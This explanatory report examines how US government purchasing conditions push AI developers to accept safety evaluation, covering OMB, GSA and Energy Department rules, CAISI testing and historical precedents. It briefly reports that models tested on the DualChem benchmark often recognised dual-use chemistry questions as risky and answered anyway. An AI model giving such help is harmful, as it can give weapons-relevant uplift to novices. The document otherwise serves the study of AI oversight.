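# Government and military purchasing of AI models as a way to get developers to submit to safety evaluation

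## How governments buy AI models and who tests them

Governments buy artificial intelligence models for much the same work as other large organisations, such as drafting and summarising text, searching records and writing software. Armed forces also want them for planning and intelligence analysis. The sellers are developers, the companies that train the models, and the cloud providers, resellers and software firms that sell those models on. Every sale comes with purchase conditions, which are what a supplier must do, disclose or accept to win or keep the contract. These conditions can include safety evaluation, which is structured testing of a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or weapons, and for harmful or unreliable behaviour.

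When a government makes a safety test a condition of purchase, the test becomes a de facto requirement for any company unwilling to lose the business, although no law imposes it and a company can always decline to sell. How much pressure this puts on a developer depends on when in the purchase the test takes place, who signed the contract, and exactly what the buyer asked for.

### One purchase from start to finish

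In an ordinary case, a US civilian agency that pays disability benefits might want a language model to summarise applicants' medical files. The main rules for such a purchase are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025 and older contracts that they renew after that date.

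The agency starts by identifying what it needs. It convenes officials from acquisition, IT, security, privacy and law, who list the risks and make a first judgement on whether the use is "high-impact". OMB applies this label to AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to government services. If caseworkers will decide claims largely based on the summaries, the label probably applies, and the use will require stricter risk management.

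Next, the agency looks at what the market offers. OMB wants the agency to see demonstrations and tests before anyone bids, where practicable, in conditions close to real use, including on the kind of network the agency uses. OMB does not require this, but the agency could go further and accept bids only for models that a government laboratory has already evaluated. One such laboratory is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

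The agency next issues the solicitation, the document that invites bids. In it, the agency discloses, where practicable, that it expects a high-impact use, and lists the documentation the winner must provide. This is also the easiest stage at which to announce a test, because a condition in the solicitation applies to every bidder, whereas after the award the agency has to negotiate with a supplier that already holds the contract.

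After receiving bids, the agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". This is the firmest instruction on testing before a contract is awarded, but an agency short of staff or time can avoid testing by concluding that it was not practicable.

OMB requires the contract to let the agency keep testing, for example every quarter. The agency uses its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see, and the supplier must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. If the agency instead lets the supplier run the tests, it must watch closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract may not stop the agency from sharing the supplier's test methods and results internally, but this provision does not cover releasing them to the public. Before the system goes live, an agency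 official must also grant an authorisation to operate, which is a security decision.

AI models differ from other complicated software in that the supplier can swap in a new version at any time, so the version that passed the test in spring may be gone by autumn. OMB's language is softest on this point, where one would expect it to be strictest. It "encourages" agencies to require that suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or roll back to the old one if the new one falls short. It says agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features. An agency that follows neither suggestion may end up using a version it never tested.

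At the end of the term, the agency either renews the contract or leaves. OMB advises it to set criteria in advance for retiring a system and to include contract protections against lock-in, such as the right to take its data elsewhere. These protections also matter for testing, because a supplier that knows the benefits agency cannot practically switch has no reason to fear being dropped for failing or refusing a test.

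The memorandum does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system, which excludes much military AI.

### Who has signed the contract

In the simplest arrangement, the agency signs a contract directly with the developer, or a central buyer such as the General Services Administration (GSA) does so for many agencies. Any testing obligation in the contract then falls on the company that trained the model and can give testers access to its internals.

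Agencies often buy access to a model through a cloud provider, or through a reseller that already has a government contract, rather than from the developer. The cloud provider or reseller is then the prime contractor, the company that answers to the government for the whole job, and the developer has a contract only with that company. A duty to permit testing binds the developer only if it "flows down", meaning that the prime contractor is required to write the same duty into its own agreement with the developer and does so. Without that term, the agency can still send the model questions and grade the answers, as any paying user can, but it cannot make the developer explain how it trained the model or hand over a version with the safeguards off. Such versions are important for testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently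 give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

An agency can also acquire a model as part of another company's product, such as a case-management system with a built-in assistant. The agency's contract is then with the software firm, and the agency may not know which model the product uses. OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text and corrects grammar, if they are widely sold to the public and have substantial uses that do not involve AI. The exemption is sensible for spelling correction, but it also means that a very capable model could reach many officials through their office software without triggering any of the tests described above. The rules also exclude contractors that choose to use AI while doing other work for the government,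 although an agency may ask them to disclose it.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A government can therefore test these models without the developer's consent or a signed agreement. In February 2026, according to the trade reporter Hansen, CAISI looked for companies that could quickly host newly released open-weight models so that it could evaluate them itself.

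### What a safety evaluation involves

Evaluators choose a harm to test for and write tasks that stand in for it. They run the model on the tasks, score the results, and compare the scores with those of a human expert or an older model, or with a risk level set in advance. Testing with the safeguards on measures how the product behaves, while testing with them off shows what a user might get by defeating them.

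A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled the questions, which cover topics including molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Most earlier tests in the area used openly harmful requests, but these questions are "dual-use", meaning the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. The test aims to measure uplift, the help a model gives a novice beyond what the novice already knows, and to find where safeguards are missing. Scale keeps the questions secret because models tend to overfit to widely circulated tests.

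Scale tested about 30 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway, and whether they answered did not correspond to the balance of risk and benefit. These results warrant some caution because Scale produced them itself and sells testing. Answering a chemistry question correctly is also only a proxy for helping someone in a laboratory.

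DualChem also shows that a test of chemistry ability has no natural pass mark. A model that scores high is more useful to chemists but may also be more dangerous to everyone else. Somebody has to decide how much ability is too much, and for which users.

The same contracts also include two other kinds of check that people confuse with safety evaluation. A neutrality test checks for political slant. A tester might ask a model for the same favour on behalf of a politician from each party and compare the replies. A security authorisation concerns the protection of data and systems. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for federal use, covers encryption, access controls and the handling of breaches, among other things. A model can pass both kinds of check and still guide a novice through the synthesis of a nerve agent.

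Draft contract language also combines different kinds of evaluation. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that in March 2026 GSA circulated a draft clause under which government tests would assess "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and whatever else the government chose. A supplier that accepts "evaluation" under such a clause accepts both safety and neutrality testing. OMB wants different tests from civilian agencies, which mostly measure whether the system does the agency's job reliably. These overlap with the part of safety evaluation that covers unreliable behaviour but hardly touch weapons or cyber attack. The benefits agency would find out whether the model garbles medical files, but it would have no particular reason to ask about nerve agents and probably no staff who could judge the answer.

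### CAISI and UK AISI

A few specialist bodies have that expertise. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its core work of evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. Its link to purchasing is a memorandum it signed with GSA in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps GSA develop methods for assessing models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out models before and after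 adopting them. CAISI does not decide who gets a contract. It is also small and rather unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its agreements with developers and GSA predate that change and use the old name.

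The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in November 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in February 2025. It tests frontier models, often before their release, and like CAISI it depends on developers' cooperation because it has no statutory power to demand a model. It differs from CAISI mainly in funding. According to ABC News, CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which would put UK AISI's at around $80 million a year. Neither body buys models for other departments, so a purchasing official who wants to use their work has to find a way to include it in the contract.

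### Four things a buyer can demand

"The supplier must submit to testing" can mean several things, and they cost the supplier very different amounts. A buyer can demand:

1. Documents about the model, such as how the developer trained it, what tests the developer ran and what went wrong in them.
2. Access, so that the buyer or a government laboratory can run its own tests.
3. A passing result, so that a bad score costs the supplier the contract or blocks an update.
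4. Acceptance of the buyer's terms of use, which settle what the government may do with the model once it has it.

Developers can supply documents with little effort, and a buyer who relies on them has to trust the developer. Giving evaluators access to the model removes that weakness, but a developer can grant full access, do badly, and still make the sale. CAISI's agreements with developers, for example, give evaluators access but set no score that a model must reach. Only requiring a passing result ties money directly to safety, but that requires a threshold, and there is no obvious way to set one for a test like DualChem. OMB requires agencies to secure access for their own evaluations and tells them to collect documents for high-impact uses, but it mostly just encourages them to ask for passing results.

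Terms of use are separate from testing requirements, and they can work against safety. GSA's draft clause would require suppliers to agree to "any lawful Government purpose", even if the developer's own usage policy forbids it. Developers see a policy that rules out certain military or surveillance uses as a safeguard, so the same contract can require a developer to prove that its model is safe and to give up one of its safeguards. A developer that refuses these terms may still be willing to accept testing.

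### No licence before release

All this matters more because US federal law does not require testing. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most cyber-capable models before wider release, but section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer can decline to take part, and leaves it to Congress to decide whether to require tests before release.

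Congress has not done so, though members have drafted many bills. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, generally for 30 days, and would usually let them deploy a model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill is with two House committees. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and want legislation, but as of 4 December there was no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

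The US government does not license AI models, but it has shown that it can stop one by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everybody. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI meanwhile held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer might find this hard to distinguish from licensing, but it was a one-off intervention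 and left no standing rule that the next model must pass a test.

The government can make a purchase condition a standing rule without waiting for a licensing law. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Congress directed OMB to ensure that AI contracts follow federal guidance, and a buyer may decide what to buy even without that directive. The condition covers only the companies that want the government's business and the models they offer it, so a developer could in principle sell agencies a tested version while the public uses another.

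## Why a developer accepts testing in order to sell to government

A developer can treat a request for testing like any other cost of winning business. If it thinks only about money, it should accept when

p × V + G > T + D + K

The terms are:

- **p, the chance of winning.** Strictly, this is how much acceptance raises the chance. If the agency turns away every untested model, refusal leaves no chance at all. If the agency would buy the model anyway, p is close to zero.
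- **V, the contract value.** Profit would be the right measure, but usually only revenue figures are public.
- **G, the indirect gains.** These are the other benefits of being a tested supplier, including any harm the developer avoids by agreeing.
- **T, the testing cost.** The developer spends staff time and computing power, and may have to prepare a special version with the safeguards off.
- **D, the cost of delay.** This is the income the developer loses if testing pushes back a release.
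- **K, the value of what the developer concedes.** It might reveal trade secrets to evaluators, or give up the right to restrict how the buyer uses the model.

The cost of testing is probably small for a large developer. CAISI runs its evaluations on a small budget, and the developer's side of the work is unlikely to cost vastly more. For a small firm, though, the same fixed cost can exceed the value of the contract.

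K depends on which demand the buyer makes. A developer that gives evaluators access gives up some secrecy, while one that accepts an "any lawful use" term, like the one in GSA's draft clause, gives up something that customers and staff may care about. OpenAI agreed to a Department of Defense contract framed around such a term in early 2026, after Anthropic had refused one. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that in the backlash, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to first place in the App Store.

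### What the contract is worth

In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's run rate (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) had been about $1 billion at the start of that year, so the agreement was worth up to 20% of it. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which would make the same $200 million about 0.3%. Even if the true run rate were a tenth of the reported figure, the agreement would be worth only about 3% of it.

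Even these percentages overstate the contract's share of Anthropic's revenue, because the ceiling is the most the department may spend over two years. If the department spent all of it evenly, Anthropic would receive $100 million a year, which is 10% of the earlier run rate and about 0.15% of the later one.

The direct revenue could therefore have been a serious reason for Anthropic to accept a test in early 2025, and it still could be for a smaller developer. It matters little to Anthropic at its 2026 size. A government contract would have to bring in $13 billion a year to be as large relative to Anthropic's revenue as $200 million was eighteen months earlier.

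### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model adds $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue, or about $27 million a day. A 30-day wait then costs about $820 million, and a 90-day wait about $2.5 billion. The entire $200 million ceiling would cover about one week of delay. Both waits are realistic, since the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 lasts up to 30 days, and TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) notes that an earlier draft reportedly had 90.

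With these numbers, a short delay can reverse the developer's decision. If the developer has an even chance of winning the full $200 million, the contract is worth $100 million to it on average. If testing costs $5 million and there is no delay, concession or indirect gain, the developer expects to gain $95 million and accepts. Four days of delay would cost it about $110 million, more than that gain, so it would decline.

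The calculation assumes that sales missed during the wait are lost for good. That is roughly right if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, or if customers sign with a rival in the meantime. If customers buy a month later instead, and the successor is also released a month later, the developer recovers much of the money. It also saves the computing costs of serving those customers during the wait.

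More importantly, a 30-day test doesn't have to delay release by 30 days. After training a model, a developer still has to run its own tests, adjust the safeguards, write documentation and secure enough computing capacity to serve customers. If government evaluators get the model at the start of this period, testing delays release only by the time it runs past the other preparations. A 30-day test causes no delay if those preparations take five weeks, but if they take three, it delays release by nine days, which costs about $250 million in the example.

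This requires the developer to have a nearly final version to hand over early, the evaluators to have staff ready to start, and the tests to find nothing that needs fixing. Delays do happen. TechTarget puts the postponement of GPT-5.6 at about two weeks, which would cost roughly $380 million at the illustrative rate. Tests of a model already on sale, such as those that civilian agencies run while comparing bids, do not delay the public release. A government that wants developers to agree may achieve more by hiring enough evaluators to start promptly than by offering a larger contract.

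### Gains outside the contract

When the contract is worth so little, a large developer that accepts testing probably has other reasons. The best documented is the business it could lose if the government excluded it. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Department of Defense designated it a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency bar a company's products from its systems and from the work contractors do for the agency. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told a court in March that at least 100 customers, from pharmaceutical to financial technology companies, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts.

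The lawyer had an interest in showing harm, and a customer who asks to pause has not necessarily left. The dispute gives some idea of what an exclusion can cost, but because it was about terms of use, it does not establish that the government would exclude a developer for refusing a test. A developer that is unsure may still accept testing to avoid the risk. TechTarget similarly suggests that the executive order's voluntary review may become an unofficial requirement for companies with government business.

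Developers also sell to government through prime contractors. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a software company whose Maven Smart System the military uses. A contractor that builds a model into its own product risks having to remove it if the government objects. Microsoft raised this risk in the Anthropic case when it asked the court to suspend the designation, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change their products and contracts "immediately". Contractors may therefore prefer models that government evaluators have already examined, but this is conjecture, as is any estimate of the sales it would bring.

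Classified work may be worth more to a developer than its direct revenue, because competitors find it hard to enter and the customer finds the product hard to give up. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on US classified networks. Tillipman, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that commanders came to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Such dependence should give a supplier bargaining power, but it did not protect Anthropic from designation. Classified work may also teach a developer things it can use in commercial products, though this is a guess.

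The idea that testing earns the trust of banks and hospitals is conjecture too. TechTarget suggests that customers may trust a vendor more if it opts into government review, but may also resent the extra oversight. A hospital would have good reason to ask what the test found, because without a pass mark it can learn little about a model's safety just from knowing that CAISI tested it.

Developers may also hope to influence the tests. A company that works with evaluators early can point out flawed questions and argue for methods that suit its products, and it may help shape a standard that its rivals later have to meet. This motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in AI.

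Competition between developers adds to the pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." He was talking about limits on use, but the same reasoning applies to tests. If every leading developer refused testing, the government would have to drop the condition or go without their models. But once one developer accepts, the others risk losing sales to it.

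### When a condition reaches the public product

A developer extends a government purchase condition to its public product when keeping a separate government version is a greater burden than applying the condition to every version. If it keeps them separate, the developer has to build, test and support two products through every update. If it applies the condition everywhere, other customers may dislike the effects, such as a higher price, slower answers or more refusals.

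For AI models, the comparison depends on the condition. Training a second frontier model for government would be very expensive, so the government and public versions will normally share the same trained parameters. A test of whether those parameters hold dangerous chemistry knowledge therefore applies to the public version too. The safeguards around the parameters, such as instructions and filters that block certain requests, cost much less to vary. If evaluators find a weakness in a filter, the developer could fix it only in the agency's version.

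The same applies to conditions that weaken safeguards. GSA's draft clause would forbid models from refusing government requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer could comply by supplying a special version to the government and leaving the public one unchanged. Axios argues that defence requirements "can become de facto rules" beyond military systems. This is most likely when a condition is expensive to confine to one customer.

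Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) also predict, in *Procurement as AI Governance*, that purchasing standards will spread, because companies that adapt to them could inspire better practice across the industry. Measurements of this effect have to come from other industries.

### Green buildings in California

LEED is a certification scheme for environmentally friendly buildings, run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. In the 2000s, some Californian cities required LEED or a similar standard for their own new buildings, but not for private ones. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private builders adopted LEED more often in those cities.

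Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and greener to begin with, so comparing them directly with other cities would be misleading. They therefore matched cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 similar cities without one. They also compared 291 matched controls with 80 cities that had no rule themselves but bordered a city that did.

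| Increase per year over matched cities | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Newly accredited LEED professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |

The 22% rise in accredited professionals is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. When Simcoe and Toffel instead compared trends before and after each rule, the effect in adopting cities was positive but not statistically significant. It remained significant in the neighbouring cities, where they had a larger sample. Planning officials in adopting cities might have favoured green projects when issuing permits, which could explain a rise in their own cities but not in neighbouring ones.

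Simcoe and Toffel think the rules solved a coordination problem. Architects and contractors had little reason to learn LEED without clients who wanted it, and property developers hesitated to commit to it without experienced architects and contractors. A city that committed to LEED for its own buildings gave the professionals a reason to train, and private clients could then hire them. Simcoe and Toffel estimate that more professionals led to more private registrations, and that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. They found no sign that the effect was larger in greener cities, as it should have been if the rules had worked by raising awareness of LEED.

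Outside evaluators could play the architects' role in AI testing, because government demand could support their trade and private customers might then hire them. Otherwise the comparison is less encouraging. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where government is a small buyer. Governments paid for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, compared with the 0.3% that one defence agreement represented for Anthropic. Builders also had their own reason to want the certificate, since other studies found that LEED buildings earned 3 to 5% more rent. Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the extra certificates improved the environment, so their evidence covers only the spread of the standard.

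### The Orange Book

The closest precedent in computing worked less well. In 1983 the US government published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which set out how to grade the security of commercial computer systems. According to the National Academies, it became a military standard and so a requirement for defence systems. A centre inside the National Security Agency evaluated products and assigned each a class. At class C2, users could control access to their own files and the system kept a record of security events. From class B1 upwards, the system itself had to enforce the labels on classified information, and from B2 the design requirements were much stricter.

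Officials expected suppliers to start at C2 and move up to higher levels, because they assumed commercial customers would also want the stricter controls. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how this plan failed. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led secure software development at Microsoft. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. That year Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation because the market was too small. IBM had built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy.

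The government had more success when it asked for a lower class of security. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most suppliers submitted their standard operating systems, and soon agencies could hardly buy a commercial one that had not been evaluated. Completed evaluations rose from an average of 3 a year in 1984–1991 to 17 in 1994, although some were re-evaluations of new versions of the same product. Of the 76 evaluations that Lipner lists up to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 were in the three highest classes.

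The cost of building a separate product for government explains much of this pattern. Suppliers could add C2 features to the product they sold to everyone, but a B2 system required a different design that commercial customers did not want, so suppliers had to recover its cost from government sales alone. Testing the capabilities of an existing AI model is like C2 in this respect, because the developer does not have to rebuild anything. A pass mark that forced developers to remove abilities their customers pay for would be more like B2.

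Suppliers also learned that helping to shape the criteria gave them little control over the evaluators. Many had joined technical discussions with the government's experts before the criteria were published. An early draft named IBM's RACF security product as an example of C2, but evaluators gave it the lower C1 grade in 1984. Evaluators later demanded extensive design documents for C2 and B1 systems, though the published requirements at those levels were minimal. A 1988 entry in the scheme's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". An AI developer that agrees to "evaluation" under a loosely worded clause takes a similar risk, since T and D can grow afterwards.

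Wide adoption did not make the products much safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. By then an international scheme was replacing the Orange Book, and in 2014 its American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Lipner grants that the Orange Book made suppliers more aware of security, and he leaves open whether they would have added the C2 features anyway. He still thinks it did more harm than good, partly because the government was too small a market to change how suppliers built their products.

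### Arguments for and against regulating by contract

Scholars disagree about whether governments should make policy through purchase conditions, even if the conditions work. The practical argument for doing so is that the government is buying the systems anyway and has to set some terms. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, observe that procurement rules can turn voluntary expectations into a condition of selling to the state, which matters in a country with no comprehensive federal AI law. Rubenstein (2021), in *Acquiring Ethical AI*, goes further and argues that procurement can check the government's use of algorithms in ways that other legal frameworks miss. An agency can ask questions while it plans a purchase, when it compares bids and during the contract, whereas a court usually sees a system only after someone has complained.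 Rubenstein argues that reform would be incomplete without procurement, but does not claim that procurement is enough.

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) object to how government agencies make purchasing decisions. When a US agency writes a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Federal law exempts contracts from the requirement to invite comments, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge an award. An agency can therefore end up with policies that nobody in government chose. Wisconsin bought software called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and judges used it in sentencing. When one defendant challenged it, the courts could not determine how the software took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who requested records on six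 algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply its algorithm and details of how it was developed.

Mulligan and Bamberger were writing about software that helps officials make decisions about people, but their objection also applies fairly well to tests of frontier models. If a contract sets the pass mark for a test like DualChem, the public may have no say in it and may never learn of it. They propose bringing expert advice and public participation into the purchase. Contracts could still include testing conditions, but the conditions would take longer to write.

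Tillipman objects that a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can rewrite it whenever they agree to. After the backlash in March 2026, Altman announced new surveillance terms for OpenAI's defence contract in a post on X. A supplier that thinks the government has broken a contract usually has to keep working and seek money later, after the disputed use has happened. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should decide questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

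This is a strong argument against relying on suppliers to restrain the government through contract terms, but a weaker one against testing conditions, because there the government restrains the supplier and can stop buying if the supplier breaks its word. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) in effect complains that the government asks for too little, describing its failure to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards as more consequential than the dispute over permitted uses. Her point about durability still applies to testing, because an administration that dislikes a condition can leave it out of the next contract without asking Congress.

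Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* points out that AI proposals in local government may bypass the conventional bidding process, so conditions attached to that process would not apply to them.

A law could keep the testing requirement in place, but a government also has good reasons to keep some freedom to choose its suppliers. A commentary in Lawfare describes a hypothetical president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most people who sided with Anthropic in 2026 would probably want that president to be able to do so. Congress could address both concerns by requiring the safety test and letting agencies choose among the models that have taken it.

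## What US civilian contracts require of AI suppliers

None of the purchasing rules published by OMB, GSA and the Department of Energy requires a model to be tested for dangerous capabilities before it can be sold to a civilian agency. Since mid-2025, the requirements on suppliers have mostly concerned political neutrality, accuracy and data protection. The rules also give the government a right to test models it has already bought, including for "safety". A buyer could add a weapons or cyber test to several of these terms with little redrafting.

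### The neutrality rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), complains of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, and of another model that told users not to "misgender" a person even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It directs agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

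- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", of which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

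The order tells OMB to let suppliers meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing such things as evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Contracts must also make the supplier pay decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract over a breach the supplier did not fix within a reasonable time. These requirements apply only to what the government buys. The order says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the ...".

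In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply these principles. The memorandum covers every LLM an agency buys, whatever its intended use. National security systems are exempt, and the Department of Defense has its own version of these rules. Agencies had to put the principles into every new LLM solicitation from December 2025 and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

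Every solicitation for an LLM must ask the supplier for:

1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
2. a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of the product;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

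The card matters most for safety. Vought notes that cards often include the risks a developer identified, what it did about them and how the model scored on benchmarks. Leading developers also tend to report their own dangerous-capability tests there, so an agency may receive those results without asking for them. But a supplier can meet the requirement to provide a card without including those results.

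An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the system prompt, a list of the kinds of output that safety filters block, and details of any training done abroad or changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It can also ask about evaluation results and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. However, the memorandum mentions red teaming only as a way to guard against "incidents of bias in generated output", and the evaluations it lists measure bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. Any extra request should focus on matters "directly relevant to the Principles", and it would be hard to argue that the results of a bioweapons test meet that standard.

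Under a footnote, agencies may use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, provided the solicitation includes the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore announce that it will give credit for thorough safety testing and score bidders' model cards on it, though it would still be relying on tests the developers ran themselves. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for allowing suppliers to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB's earlier acquisition memorandum partly addresses the problem of self-evaluation by directing agencies to test proposed systems themselves where practicable.

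### How the Energy Department applied them

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated 8 May, turns the memorandum into working instructions for the department. It covers contracts in which AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. It excludes national security systems and, for now, management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

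If the department wanted a model to search maintenance records, the office that needed it would first write an impact assessment, which rates the use as low, moderate or high impact and covers privacy, cybersecurity, bias testing and human oversight. A high-impact system needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer before the award, along with legal and cybersecurity review. The solicitation sets minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance and requires bidders to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. The system must go through validation testing for "accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities, and operational robustness" before the department deploys it.

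This validation is the closest any of these rules come to a compulsory safety test. It takes place before deployment, and its accuracy threshold works somewhat like a pass mark. It tests for unreliable behaviour, which is only one part of safety evaluation. "Security vulnerabilities" could perhaps include tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, though the phrase more naturally refers to keeping intruders out of the system. The list does not cover whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. The department looks after US nuclear weapons, but much of its weapons work falls under the letter's exclusions, which may explain the omission.

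The letter comes with a contract clause that the supplier must pass on to subcontractors at every tier. The supplier has to test for bias, for example with pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics, and give the department summary results on request. It must check every year that the system still complies, and give advance notice of changes that are reasonably likely to affect the safety, factuality or neutrality of the outputs.

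The clause is broader than OMB's memorandum on one point. A supplier must, at the department's request, describe the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed". This wording is not limited to bias, so an official could use it to ask about weapons or cyber tests. But it covers only testing that has taken place, so a supplier whose model never went through a weapons test could say so without breaching the clause.

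### GSA's clause, from March to September 2026

GSA's terms affect more purchases than a single department's because many agencies buy through GSA. In August 2025 it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that state and local governments can also buy from the Schedule. A supplier that rejects a standard Schedule term may lose access to all these buyers. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned that suppliers on the Schedule would have 60 days to accept GSA's proposed AI terms or leave.

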